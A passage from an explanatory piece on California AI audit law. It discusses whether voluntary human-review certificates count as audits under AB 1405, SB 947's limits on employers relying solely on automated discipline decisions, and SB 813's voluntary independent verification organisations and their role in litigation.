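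A certificate of human judgement might not be a covered audit, because the definition includes only audits of controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". If no California law required officials to review the benefit score, a voluntary certificate would probably fall outside it. This may differ for employers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Newsom signed another law on 30 September, SB 947, which prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An audit of whether managers really review those decisions could then concern a process that state law makes necessary, though neither law mentions the tests described here.

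SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Mondaq notes that neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires companies to obtain an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to the case but not conclusive. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for an audit, and a court can still ask what the auditor tested.
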